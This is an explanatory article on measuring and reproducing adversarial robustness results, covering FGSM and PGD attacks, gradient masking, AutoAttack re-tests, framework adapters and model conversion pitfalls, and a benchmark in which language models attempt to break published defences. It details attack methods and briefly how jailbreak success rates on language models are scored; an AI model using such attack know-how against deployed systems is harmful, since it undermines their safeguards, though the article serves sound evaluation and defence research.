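# Shared experimental platforms and the reproducibility of adversarial robustness research

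## How robustness is measured and what it means to reproduce a result

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost too small to see could make image classifiers give wrong answers. Researchers measure robustness by attacking a model and counting how often it still answers correctly. The count depends on both the model and the attack software, so two groups can test the same model in good faith and publish very different numbers.

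The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". The change came from a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

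$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking only its sign means every pixel moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that these small changes have a large effect because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

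### Threat models, robust accuracy and attack success rate

A claim of robustness needs a stated opponent. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Knowledge runs from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. For images, the capability is usually a limit on how far the altered input may lie from the original:

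$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much an attack can change an image. With the $\ell_\infty$ distance it caps the change to any single pixel value, and with the $\ell_2$ distance it caps the straight-line length of the whole change. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. Some papers use 0.031, or about 7.9 on the same scale. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the two budgets separately. Differences this small tend to get lost when one group copies another's setup from a paper.

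Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images, the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, give in words comes to this:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 0 if any allowed change makes the model answer wrongly.

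Work on language models more often uses the attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that someone or something judged successful. If $P_i$ is a harmful request, $\tau$ the attack's rewriting of it and $M$ the model under test, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(\tau(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

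where $J$ is a judge, often another language model, that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this number as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the threat model defines. Two ASRs support a comparison only if the underlying probabilities are themselves comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own. An image classifier needs no judge, because the test set already has the correct label.

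### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it forward as a nearly universal test among attacks that rely on gradients. It repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size and corrects the result after each step:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
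2. Run the model forward on the current image and compute the loss against the correct label.
3. Run backward through the model to get the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
4. Move every pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project: pull any pixel that has gone further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values valid for an image.
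6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass, so the number of steps times the number of restarts determines the total number of queries. Carlini and colleagues point out that few sensible threat models would let an attacker run 100 steps but not 1,000. Testers usually choose a low step count to save computation.

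The attack used also affects the measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty, all at an $\varepsilon$ of 8. Part of the difference between the two PGD results may be due to the step size. Each step had size 2, so seven steps can move a pixel at most 14 units, while the allowed range is 16 units wide. A pixel that randomly starts at one edge of the range therefore cannot reach the other in seven steps.

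The same twenty-step run also yields two attack success rates, depending on which images are counted. Under attack, the model gets 54.2% of all test images wrong. If the tester counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the rate is 41.5 out of 87.3, or 47.5%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image has to be classified correctly. An attack success rate reported without its denominator is therefore ambiguous by several percentage points.

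### Why most errors make a defence look better

Nobody can compute the minimum in the definition of robust accuracy for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to Croce and colleagues. An attack $A$ replaces the search over all of $\Delta$ with one candidate per image, and what a laboratory reports is

$$\mathrm{RA}_A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}(f)$$

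The inequality holds image by image. If the attack finds a change that fools the model, the true minimum for that image is 0 too. If the attack finds nothing, the minimum may be 1, or a better attack may exist. Any single attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Too few steps, a bad step size or a bug in the gradient code will all push the measured score up and leave the true score where it was. (Certified methods, which prove that no allowed change can fool the model on a given image, supply a lower bound, but often one far below the truth.)

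Mistakes can also make a model look less robust than it is. Code can let a pixel stray past $\varepsilon$, or run the attack on a copy of the model with the wrong preprocessing. These mistakes are easier to catch, because anyone can check a successful adversarial example by measuring its distance from the original and running the model on it. A failed attack leaves nothing comparable to inspect, and Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how people apply them. The check on successful attacks is much less reliable for language models, because a lenient judge can count a harmless answer as a success and raise the ASR.

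An attack can also fail without any bug. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, and Croce and Hein wrote out its gradient. Let $z_i$ be the model's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it derives from the scores:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term approaches zero and the computer rounds the result to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing the model's decisions. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead or vanish even though adversarial examples exist.

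A gradient-free attack that beats gradient-based ones is strong evidence of gradient masking, according to Carlini and colleagues. Against a defence by Xiao and colleagues, random search reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack in the same tests reduced it only to 32.34%. The paper that introduced the defence had reported 52.4%.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to guard against such failures. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, the same variant with a loss that ignores the scale of the raw scores, an attack that looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. On 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the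 original paper in every case but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of them. In the one exception, the figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original group had run PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each.

The table includes four of these models: the one by Mądry and colleagues, and defences by Zhang and Wang, Kim and Wang, and Atzmon and colleagues. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. The budget is 8/255 for every model except the one by Atzmon and colleagues, which has a budget of 0.031.

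| Defence | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Cross-entropy attack alone | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 36.64 |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.64 | 34.22 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 40.22 |

Zhang and Wang's defence scores more than 13 points higher than the model of Mądry and colleagues on the published figures but more than 7 points lower on the re-tested ones. A reader who used the published figures to choose a training method to build on would therefore have picked the weaker one.

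The robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack is also an upper bound. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automatically assembled a different set of attacks and ran it on 45 leading defences. For 29 of them, these attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the best previously known evaluation.

### A worked example: 60% and 35%

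Suppose two laboratories test the same defence, using the same trained model, the same 1,000 images and the same $\varepsilon$. Laboratory A finds that the model still classifies 600 of the images correctly under attack, and reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Laboratory B finds that it classifies only 350 correctly, and reports 35%.

If B's adversarial examples are valid, the true robust accuracy is at most 35% and A's figure is a looser upper bound, so it would be a mistake to average the two or treat them as noisy measurements of a value near 47%. A's run can still lower the bound. If A fooled the model on 30 images where B failed, the combined figure is 32%, because robust accuracy is defined by the worst case for each image.

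B may have accidentally exceeded the budget on some images. Someone can check this by measuring B's 650 successful images. If 100 of them exceed the budget, B's score rises to 45%, which is still well below 60%, so A's claim is still wrong.

The results for Zhang and Wang and for Kim and Wang are close to these invented numbers. In both cases, the table shows that a cross-entropy attack with automatic step sizes gives roughly the published figure, while the full set of attacks lowers accuracy by more than 20 further points. This suggests that the original attacks were too weak. Laboratory A could likewise have reported 60% without making a programming mistake. Anyone who repeats A's attack exactly may well get 60% again, so a successful repetition may not be good evidence that the defense is robust.

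### Rerun, reimplementation and re-test

Researchers use the terms for reproducibility inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result "reproduced" if another team obtains it with the original authors' code and data, and "replicated" if another team obtains it with its own independently developed material. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls a result "robust" if it holds when new code is used on the same data, but in this field the word already describes a model's resistance to adversarial attack. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found eight distinct topics under the heading of reproducibility.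 Three plainer terms avoid most of the confusion.

A **rerun** uses the original code. If B downloads A's code and gets 60%, B has shown that the number came from that code and that nobody mistyped it or left out a crucial setting, but has learned nothing about the defence. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes the same point about machine learning as a whole, noting that running the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but the result can still be wrong.

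A **reimplementation** puts the same method into new code. If it gives the same number, the published description was complete enough to work from, and the result does not depend on a quirk of one codebase. Descriptions are often less complete than they look. Read literally, the PGD formula printed by Mądry and colleagues takes the gradient at the original image on every step instead of at the current image. An experienced reader corrects this without noticing, but code that followed the formula exactly would run a different and probably weaker attack.

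Reimplementation is also slow. Carlini and colleagues mention a well-known analysis of defences from a 2018 conference, in which rebuilding the defences took five times longer than attacking them. In the worked example, a faithful reimplementation of A's attack would give 60% again if the weakness lies in the method. If it gave 35%, A's code probably had a bug, though the new programmer might also have improved the attack by accident, and it would take some investigation to tell which.

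A **re-test**, which is what B did, tests the same claim with a new attack or new data. Of these exercises, only a re-test bears directly on the claim of robustness, because that claim covers every change within the budget. If the defence fails under the original threat model, so does the claim. A defence that survives gives somewhat more reason to believe the claim, and how much more depends on how strong the attack was. Carlini and colleagues give little weight to attacks that are not adaptive, meaning designed for the particular defence.

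Reruns take the fewest resources of the three and are the easiest to organise, but they provide the least evidence about whether a model is robust. Every rerun in a field could match the original result while researchers still trusted many broken defences.

### Software layers and the case for a reference implementation

An evaluation uses several layers of software, and each can keep part of the procedure the same across laboratories. The deep-learning framework, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, runs the model and computes its gradients. If laboratories use the same version of the same framework, the basic numerical operations are the same, or nearly the same on different hardware. An attack library, such as CleverHans, Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, fixes the steps of each attack and its default settings. An evaluation harness also fixes the test images, the models, the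 budgets and the scoring rule.

A public leaderboard can also make one group responsible for testing. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on each model independently of the model's developers, with one perturbation budget per table, and lists a lower accuracy if someone else's attack has found one. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, have random components or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard, the main CIFAR-10 table had 98 models. The most robust had an accuracy of 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

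*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, first posted in 2016 and revised as the software grew) made an early case for sharing attack code. Reported accuracy under attack depends on both the model and the implementation of the attack, so a high figure may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poorly implemented. If two groups write their own attacks, the gap between their results could come from either source. Benchmarks without a standard implementation are therefore not comparable with each other. When everyone uses the same code and settings, differences in the attack code can no longer explain differences in the results.

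Papernot and colleagues use version numbers to show which benchmark results can be compared. If fixing a bug changes any benchmark result, the next release gets a new major version number, and researchers should compare only results from the same major version. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) has a similar rule, but a change that can affect results might raise only the minor number, so both the major and minor numbers must match for results to be compared.

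The same attack name can mean different things in different libraries. FGSM in CleverHans takes $\varepsilon$ as a setting and returns an image altered by that amount. In the 2017 version of Foolbox, FGSM searches for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fools the model. The CleverHans report also prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, which is a small reason to treat the code, rather than the text, as the reference.

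The incomparability argument holds up well. Shared code removes the differences between testers, but a given attack can still fail badly on one defence and hardly at all on another. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a model is robust, although Papernot and colleagues promise researchers who use the library that it does. In the table above, Croce and Hein ran the same implementation of a cross-entropy attack on every model, and Zhang and Wang's defence scored almost 20 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' model. Under the full set of attacks, Mądry and colleagues' model scored higher.

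The library also did not cover test data or preprocessing, which Papernot and colleagues left users to handle and report. Its attacks ran on TensorFlow, so a group with a PyTorch model had to translate the model or the attacks, or write code to connect them, before it could use the reference code.

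## What can change when a model or attack moves between PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX

Attack code written for PyTorch does not run on a model built in TensorFlow or JAX. Even requesting a gradient works differently in each framework. In PyTorch, the programmer marks the input as needing a gradient, runs the model, calls a backward function and reads the gradient from the input. In TensorFlow, the programmer records the computation on a "tape" and then uses the tape to compute the gradient. In JAX, the programmer passes in a function and gets back a second function that computes the gradient of the first. Rewriting the attack, converting the model or putting an adapter between the two can each change the measured robustness, even if every setting that papers normally report stays the same.

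### How a framework-neutral library works

An adapter is a thin layer of code around the model. The attack passes it an image and a label, and the adapter returns the model's outputs or the gradient of a loss. PGD needs nothing else from the framework, because moving the pixels and pulling them back within $\varepsilon$ of their original values is ordinary arithmetic. A programmer can therefore write the attack once and add an adapter for each framework.

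Rauber and colleagues released Foolbox in 2017 with adapters for six frameworks, partly because the code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single framework. Foolbox passed data through NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, which runs on the main processor. Models usually run on a graphics processor, so the attack had to copy images and gradients between the two processors.

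*EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) gives arrays from PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy one common set of operations. Each EagerPy array keeps a reference to the original array and passes every operation to that array's own framework, which removes the need to copy the data. Gradients were the hardest part to unify, and Rauber and colleagues did this by rebuilding JAX's approach in PyTorch and TensorFlow. They also wrote a large suite of tests for consistency between the frameworks, which new code must pass before it is added. Foolbox 3 is a complete rewrite on top of EagerPy.

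Foolbox's extra layer seems to add very little time. *AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) reports that a 20-step PGD attack over the CIFAR-10 training images took 3.67 minutes in Foolbox and 3.63 minutes in AdverTorch, a library that works only with PyTorch.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also uses adapters. The user wraps a model in a class for its framework, and the attacks call that class. ART's documentation lists TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet, as well as libraries for other kinds of model, such as scikit-learn. The list does not include JAX, but it ends in "etc." As of June 2026, the newest release was 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page.

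CleverHans 4.0.0 supports PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX without an adapter of this kind. Each framework has its own folder of attack code, as Wenink noted a few days after the release. The PyTorch and JAX versions of PGD are separate programs, so a bug fixed in one can remain in the other. The folders may also contain different attacks, because the developers prioritize PyTorch. Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page still listed 4.0.0 as the latest release in April 2026.

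*Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolbox from Baidu with adapters for PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet. The toolbox's attack code is based on the first version of Foolbox, so if AdvBox and Foolbox 1 agree on a result, that is only weak evidence that either is correct.

Libraries tied to PyTorch avoid much of the translation between frameworks. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes AdverTorch, which splits each gradient-based attack into a prediction function, a loss function and a routine that alters the input. The routine does not depend on the details of the other two, so the same loop can run PGD or an attack on a model's internal features. Working inside one framework also makes it easy to adjust the gradient. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, AdverTorch can run the real step in the forward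 pass and substitute a simpler function in the backward pass. Anyone with a TensorFlow or JAX model must convert it to PyTorch first. In June 2024, all seven libraries that Catal and Günther compared supported PyTorch and four supported TensorFlow.

### What an adapter has to carry over

An adapter can return arrays of the right shape and still misrepresent the model. The simplest mistake is using the wrong input range. Some models take pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on a 0–255 model, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.03 of one 8-bit step. Foolbox takes the lowest and highest allowed values from the user and divides distances by the difference, so a given distance is the same fraction of the input range for both models if the user gives the right bounds.

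Normalisation is harder to keep track of. Many models need each pixel value to have a mean subtracted and then be divided by a standard deviation. This step can be in the image-loading code, the adapter or the model itself. If it happens twice or not at all, accuracy on unaltered images drops and the tester will probably notice. If it happens once but in the wrong place, that accuracy is unaffected but the perturbation budget is wrong.

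Channel order can mean either the position of the colour channels in an image array or the order of the colours themselves. PyTorch usually stores the channels before height and width, and TensorFlow usually puts them last. Mixing up these layouts tends to crash the program, so the mistake rarely reaches a paper. Swapping red and blue is easier to miss because it doesn't cause a crash. Foolbox 2.1.0 added an option to reverse the colour channels for models that need it, according to release notes on PyUp.

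A model may output logits, the raw scores for each class, or probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits. AdverTorch's classifier attacks take logits. CleverHans made its attacks consistent on this point in version 3.0.0, according to release notes on Safety CLI. If an attack receives probabilities and treats them as logits, it applies softmax a second time. A quick test for this is to check the cross-entropy loss on a correct and fully confident answer. With ten classes, the loss should be close to 0, but after a second softmax it is $\ln\big((e+9)/e\big)$, or about 1.46.

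Some layers also behave differently during training. Dropout switches off units at random. Batch normalisation uses averages from the current batch, so the model's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In PyTorch's training mode, batch normalisation also updates its stored averages on every forward pass, so a long attack can gradually change the model being tested.

Numerical precision is the last setting that can change. Most image classifiers compute with 32-bit numbers, but NumPy uses 64 bits by default. JAX converts 64-bit arrays to 32 bits unless the user enables 64-bit support.

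### A budget of 8/255 that permits 2/255

Suppose the code that loads the images also normalises them, and the attack receives the normalised values. Let $x$ be a pixel value between 0 and 1, $m$ the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $u$ the value that the attack receives:

$$u = \frac{x-m}{s}$$

The tester sets $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so the attack can change $u$ by up to $8/255$. Converting back to pixels multiplies every change by $s$. For the red channel of CIFAR-10, $s$ is about 0.247:

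$$|x'-x| = s\,|u'-u| \le 0.247 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx \frac{1.98}{255}$$

The paper reports a budget of 8 steps on the 8-bit scale, but the attack used only about 2. To get the intended budget, the tester would have to enter $\varepsilon/s$, which is about 0.127, or 32.4/255. The other two colour channels have slightly different standard deviations, so each channel gets a slightly different budget.

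The linear estimate from Goodfellow and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, a change of 8/255 in every value can shift the score by $0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 3072$, or about 0.96. The smaller budget allows a shift of only 0.24. If the model classifies an image correctly by a margin of 0.5, the correct attack would change the prediction but the faulty one would not. There seems to be no published measurement of how many points this fault adds to robust accuracy on a real benchmark.

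A related mistake has the opposite effect and makes the model look much weaker than it is. After normalisation with a mean of 0.491, red values run from about −1.99 to 2.06. An attack that still clips its output to the range 0 to 1 raises every value below the mean to the mean and lowers every value above 1 to 1. This puts the image far outside the budget.

A tester can catch both mistakes by converting the altered images back to ordinary pixel values and checking the largest change. PGD usually pushes many pixels to the edge of the allowed range, so if no pixel has moved by more than 2 in a run with a stated budget of 8, something is wrong.

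### A gradient that rounds to zero

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as a model becomes more confident, as Croce and Hein's formula showed. What happens next depends on the arithmetic and on which outputs the adapter makes available. Take a model with two classes, where the correct class $y$ has a logit of 120 and the other class $j$ has a logit of 0. The probability of the wrong class is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{120}+e^{0}} \approx e^{-120} \approx 8 \times 10^{-53}$$

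With only two classes, $p_y - 1 = -p_j$, so the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The bracket gives the direction for the attack and may be of ordinary size, but the factor in front, $p_j$, is too small for the standard 32-bit format, whose smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores $p_j$ as exactly zero, which makes every entry of the gradient zero. PGD moves the image according to the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image stays at its random starting point whether the attack runs for 10 steps or 10,000. Unless that starting point happens to fool the model, the image counts as robust.

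An adapter that returns only probabilities makes this worse, because it returns a 1 and a 0, and the attack cannot recover a gap of 120 from those. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes even with access to logits, but logits let the attack use a different loss. The simplest is $z_j - z_y$, whose gradient is the bracket above without the tiny factor.

Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale on the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With no division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Rescaling alone was enough to give a much more accurate estimate. To avoid choosing a divisor, they designed a loss in which the scale cancels out:

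$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{a-b}$$

where $a$ is the largest logit and $b$ the third-largest. A version of this loss that aims at particular wrong classes brought the model's robust accuracy down to 41.16%, close to the 40.22% that the full set of attacks reached.

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, seemed strong because of the same fault. It trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" $T$ and then removes the division for testing, which makes the logits $T$ times larger. With $T = 100$, the probabilities of the wrong classes are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) put the division by $T$ back during the attack. This restored the gradients, and the attack showed that the defended network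 was no more secure than an ordinary one.

The gradient can be wrong at gaps well below 120. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. Code that computes $p_y - 1$ then gets zero, although $p_j$ stays nonzero up to a gap of about 100. Between these two gaps, the attack keeps the part of the gradient that raises the wrong class's score but loses the part that lowers the correct class's score. The pixels still change, but in a distorted direction, and a check for zero gradients does not detect the error. In 64-bit arithmetic, $p_j$ remains nonzero at a gap of 120, but $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the gap exceeds about 37.

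Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed underflow and rounding as causes of overestimated robustness in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. An earlier method by Yu and others divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, so the rescaled gap is always 1. In the example above, $p_j$ would rise from $8 \times 10^{-53}$ to about 0.27. The 2025 paper instead sets the rescaled gap to a value derived to minimise the error, and reports stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A tester can use any of these remedies only if the adapter provides logits.

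### Models measured before and after conversion

Converting the model instead of adapting the attack can change the function the model computes, even when the weights are identical. Batch normalisation, for example, adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. The default is 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.001 in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. If someone copies the weights from PyTorch but keeps the Keras default, the normalised values in a channel with a variance of 0.01 will be almost 5% smaller than in PyTorch.

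Few controlled experiments measure how conversion affects robustness, and no published one appears to move a trained model directly between PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and then generate new attacks on it in each. The closest is *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022), which covers conversion from Keras and PyTorch to ONNX, an open exchange format, and CoreML, Apple's format for running models on its devices. The researchers trained ten copies of each model and picked 1,000 images that the model classified correctly both before and after conversion. They attacked the original model with FGSM and with Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, and then ran the same altered images through the converted model.

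Converting the image classifiers to ONNX changed almost nothing. Converting from Keras to CoreML changed accuracy on unaltered images by no more than 0.02 points for both models in the table, but FGSM's success rate rose from 46% to 90% for LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and from 43% to 89% for ResNet-18. The table gives the percentage of images that the original and converted models labelled differently.

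| Model | Framework | CoreML, unaltered images | ONNX, FGSM images | CoreML, FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Keras | 0 | 0 | 92.27 |
| LeNet-5 | PyTorch | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18 | Keras | 0.70 | 0.1 | 89.01 |
| ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The two large differences on these FGSM images, 0.17 for LeNet-5 and 0.15 for ResNet-18, seem more likely to come from a fault in the conversion, or in how the altered images reached the converted model, than from rounding. If the outputs are probabilities, two models that each put full confidence in a different class out of ten differ by 0.2 per class on average. The measured differences are close to that, so the two versions often gave different answers with high confidence. The study does not establish the cause.

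Replaying old adversarial examples also doesn't establish how robust the converted model is. The images were made for the original model, so a low success rate on the converted one might only mean that a new attack would need different perturbations. Similar success rates can mislead too. For a PyTorch GRU text classifier, the success rate stayed almost the same after conversion to ONNX, yet the two versions disagreed on 36% of the adversarial texts.

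Other comparisons train a new model in each framework, which mixes the effect of the framework with the effect of training. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) found that models with the same design and training settings differed in robustness across four frameworks, and that those trained in Microsoft's CNTK were generally the most robust. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (2021) found no consistent winner between TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. These mobile frameworks did not provide gradients at the time, so nobody could run a white-box attack directly on the converted model.

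### Which faults a common interface prevents

A common interface is an effective way to remove differences in the attack itself. With Foolbox 3, PyTorch and JAX users run the same update rule, projection and defaults, and EagerPy's tests should catch an operation that gives different results in the two frameworks. An interface with explicit bounds and preprocessing also requires users to state settings that would otherwise be hard to find in a script.

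An adapter cannot check whether the settings it is given are correct. If it receives normalised images with bounds meant for raw pixels, or probabilities in place of logits, it returns a plausible score and no error message. Measuring accuracy on unaltered images will usually reveal swapped colour channels or a wrong input range, but not a shrunken perturbation budget or a vanished gradient, both of which make a defence look better. Two laboratories that use the same wrapper script will also share its mistakes, so their results will agree even if they are wrong.

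Errors in the shared code spread in the same way. CleverHans 3.0.1 fixed a bug in PGD's $\varepsilon$ argument, according to the release notes on Safety CLI. The library's numbering rule requires a new major version for any fix that changes a benchmark result, but this fix was released as a patch. Either it affected no benchmark or the release did not follow the rule, in which case a reader who relied on the version number would have had no warning that results had changed.

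Published reporting rules cover only some of what can change between frameworks. For Foolbox, Rauber and colleagues asked users to state the version, inputs, attacks, non-default settings, success criterion and distance measure. Ding and colleagues asked for the loss, budget, step count, step size and whether the start was random. Papernot and colleagues asked for details of preprocessing as well. None of the three lists includes whether the model returned logits or probabilities, whether it was in training or evaluation mode, or what numerical precision it used.

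## What public code shows about running, maintaining and adopting research software

When a paper leaves out a setting such as the numerical precision, readers can look for it in the authors' code, but only if the code is public and still runs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) did the largest check of this for adversarial defences while working on *AutoAdvExBench*. They wanted to test whether language models could break published defences on their own, so they needed as many working defences as they could find.

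### From 612,495 papers to 46 that ran

Carlini and colleagues began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted on arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then dropped the papers without a link to code and checked the rest by hand. They kept 211 that were certainly defences, had public code and differed from one another. Many defences are variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. They included only a few of these because an attacker can treat most of the variants alike.

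Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, and the final collection came from 46 papers, or 22% of the 211. (It has 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences also have a version by another group.)

Old libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of TensorFlow 0.11, from 2016. Other repositories did not explain how to install the packages they needed or how to train the defended model.

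Carlini and colleagues add that they are "not claiming these papers are incorrect". In many cases they could not assemble a Python environment with the right packages. A failed rerun of this kind does not show whether the defence works.

The 22% is only a rough guide to the field. The 211 papers were chosen for variety, not at random. Some of the original authors helped to get their code working, so a stranger working alone would probably have got code from fewer than 46 papers to run. More time per paper might have got others working. Code can also run without reproducing the published numbers.

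The other 165 papers are hard to re-test because an attacker needs a working copy of the defence, and rebuilding one from its description can take much longer than attacking it. A weak defence may therefore keep its published score for years because its code is broken. Equally weak defences with tidy code are more likely to be re-tested and found weak, so lists of broken defences probably depend partly on whose code was easy to run.

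### Tidy teaching code and original research code

*AutoAdvExBench* also has 24 defences from a self-study course that Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote at Google, in which defences from the literature are rewritten to be as simple as possible to analyse. For every defence in either set, the language model gets the source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defended classifier. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. This threshold is demanding for the attacker, because a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 41% still counts as unbroken, even if its reported robust accuracy was 70%.

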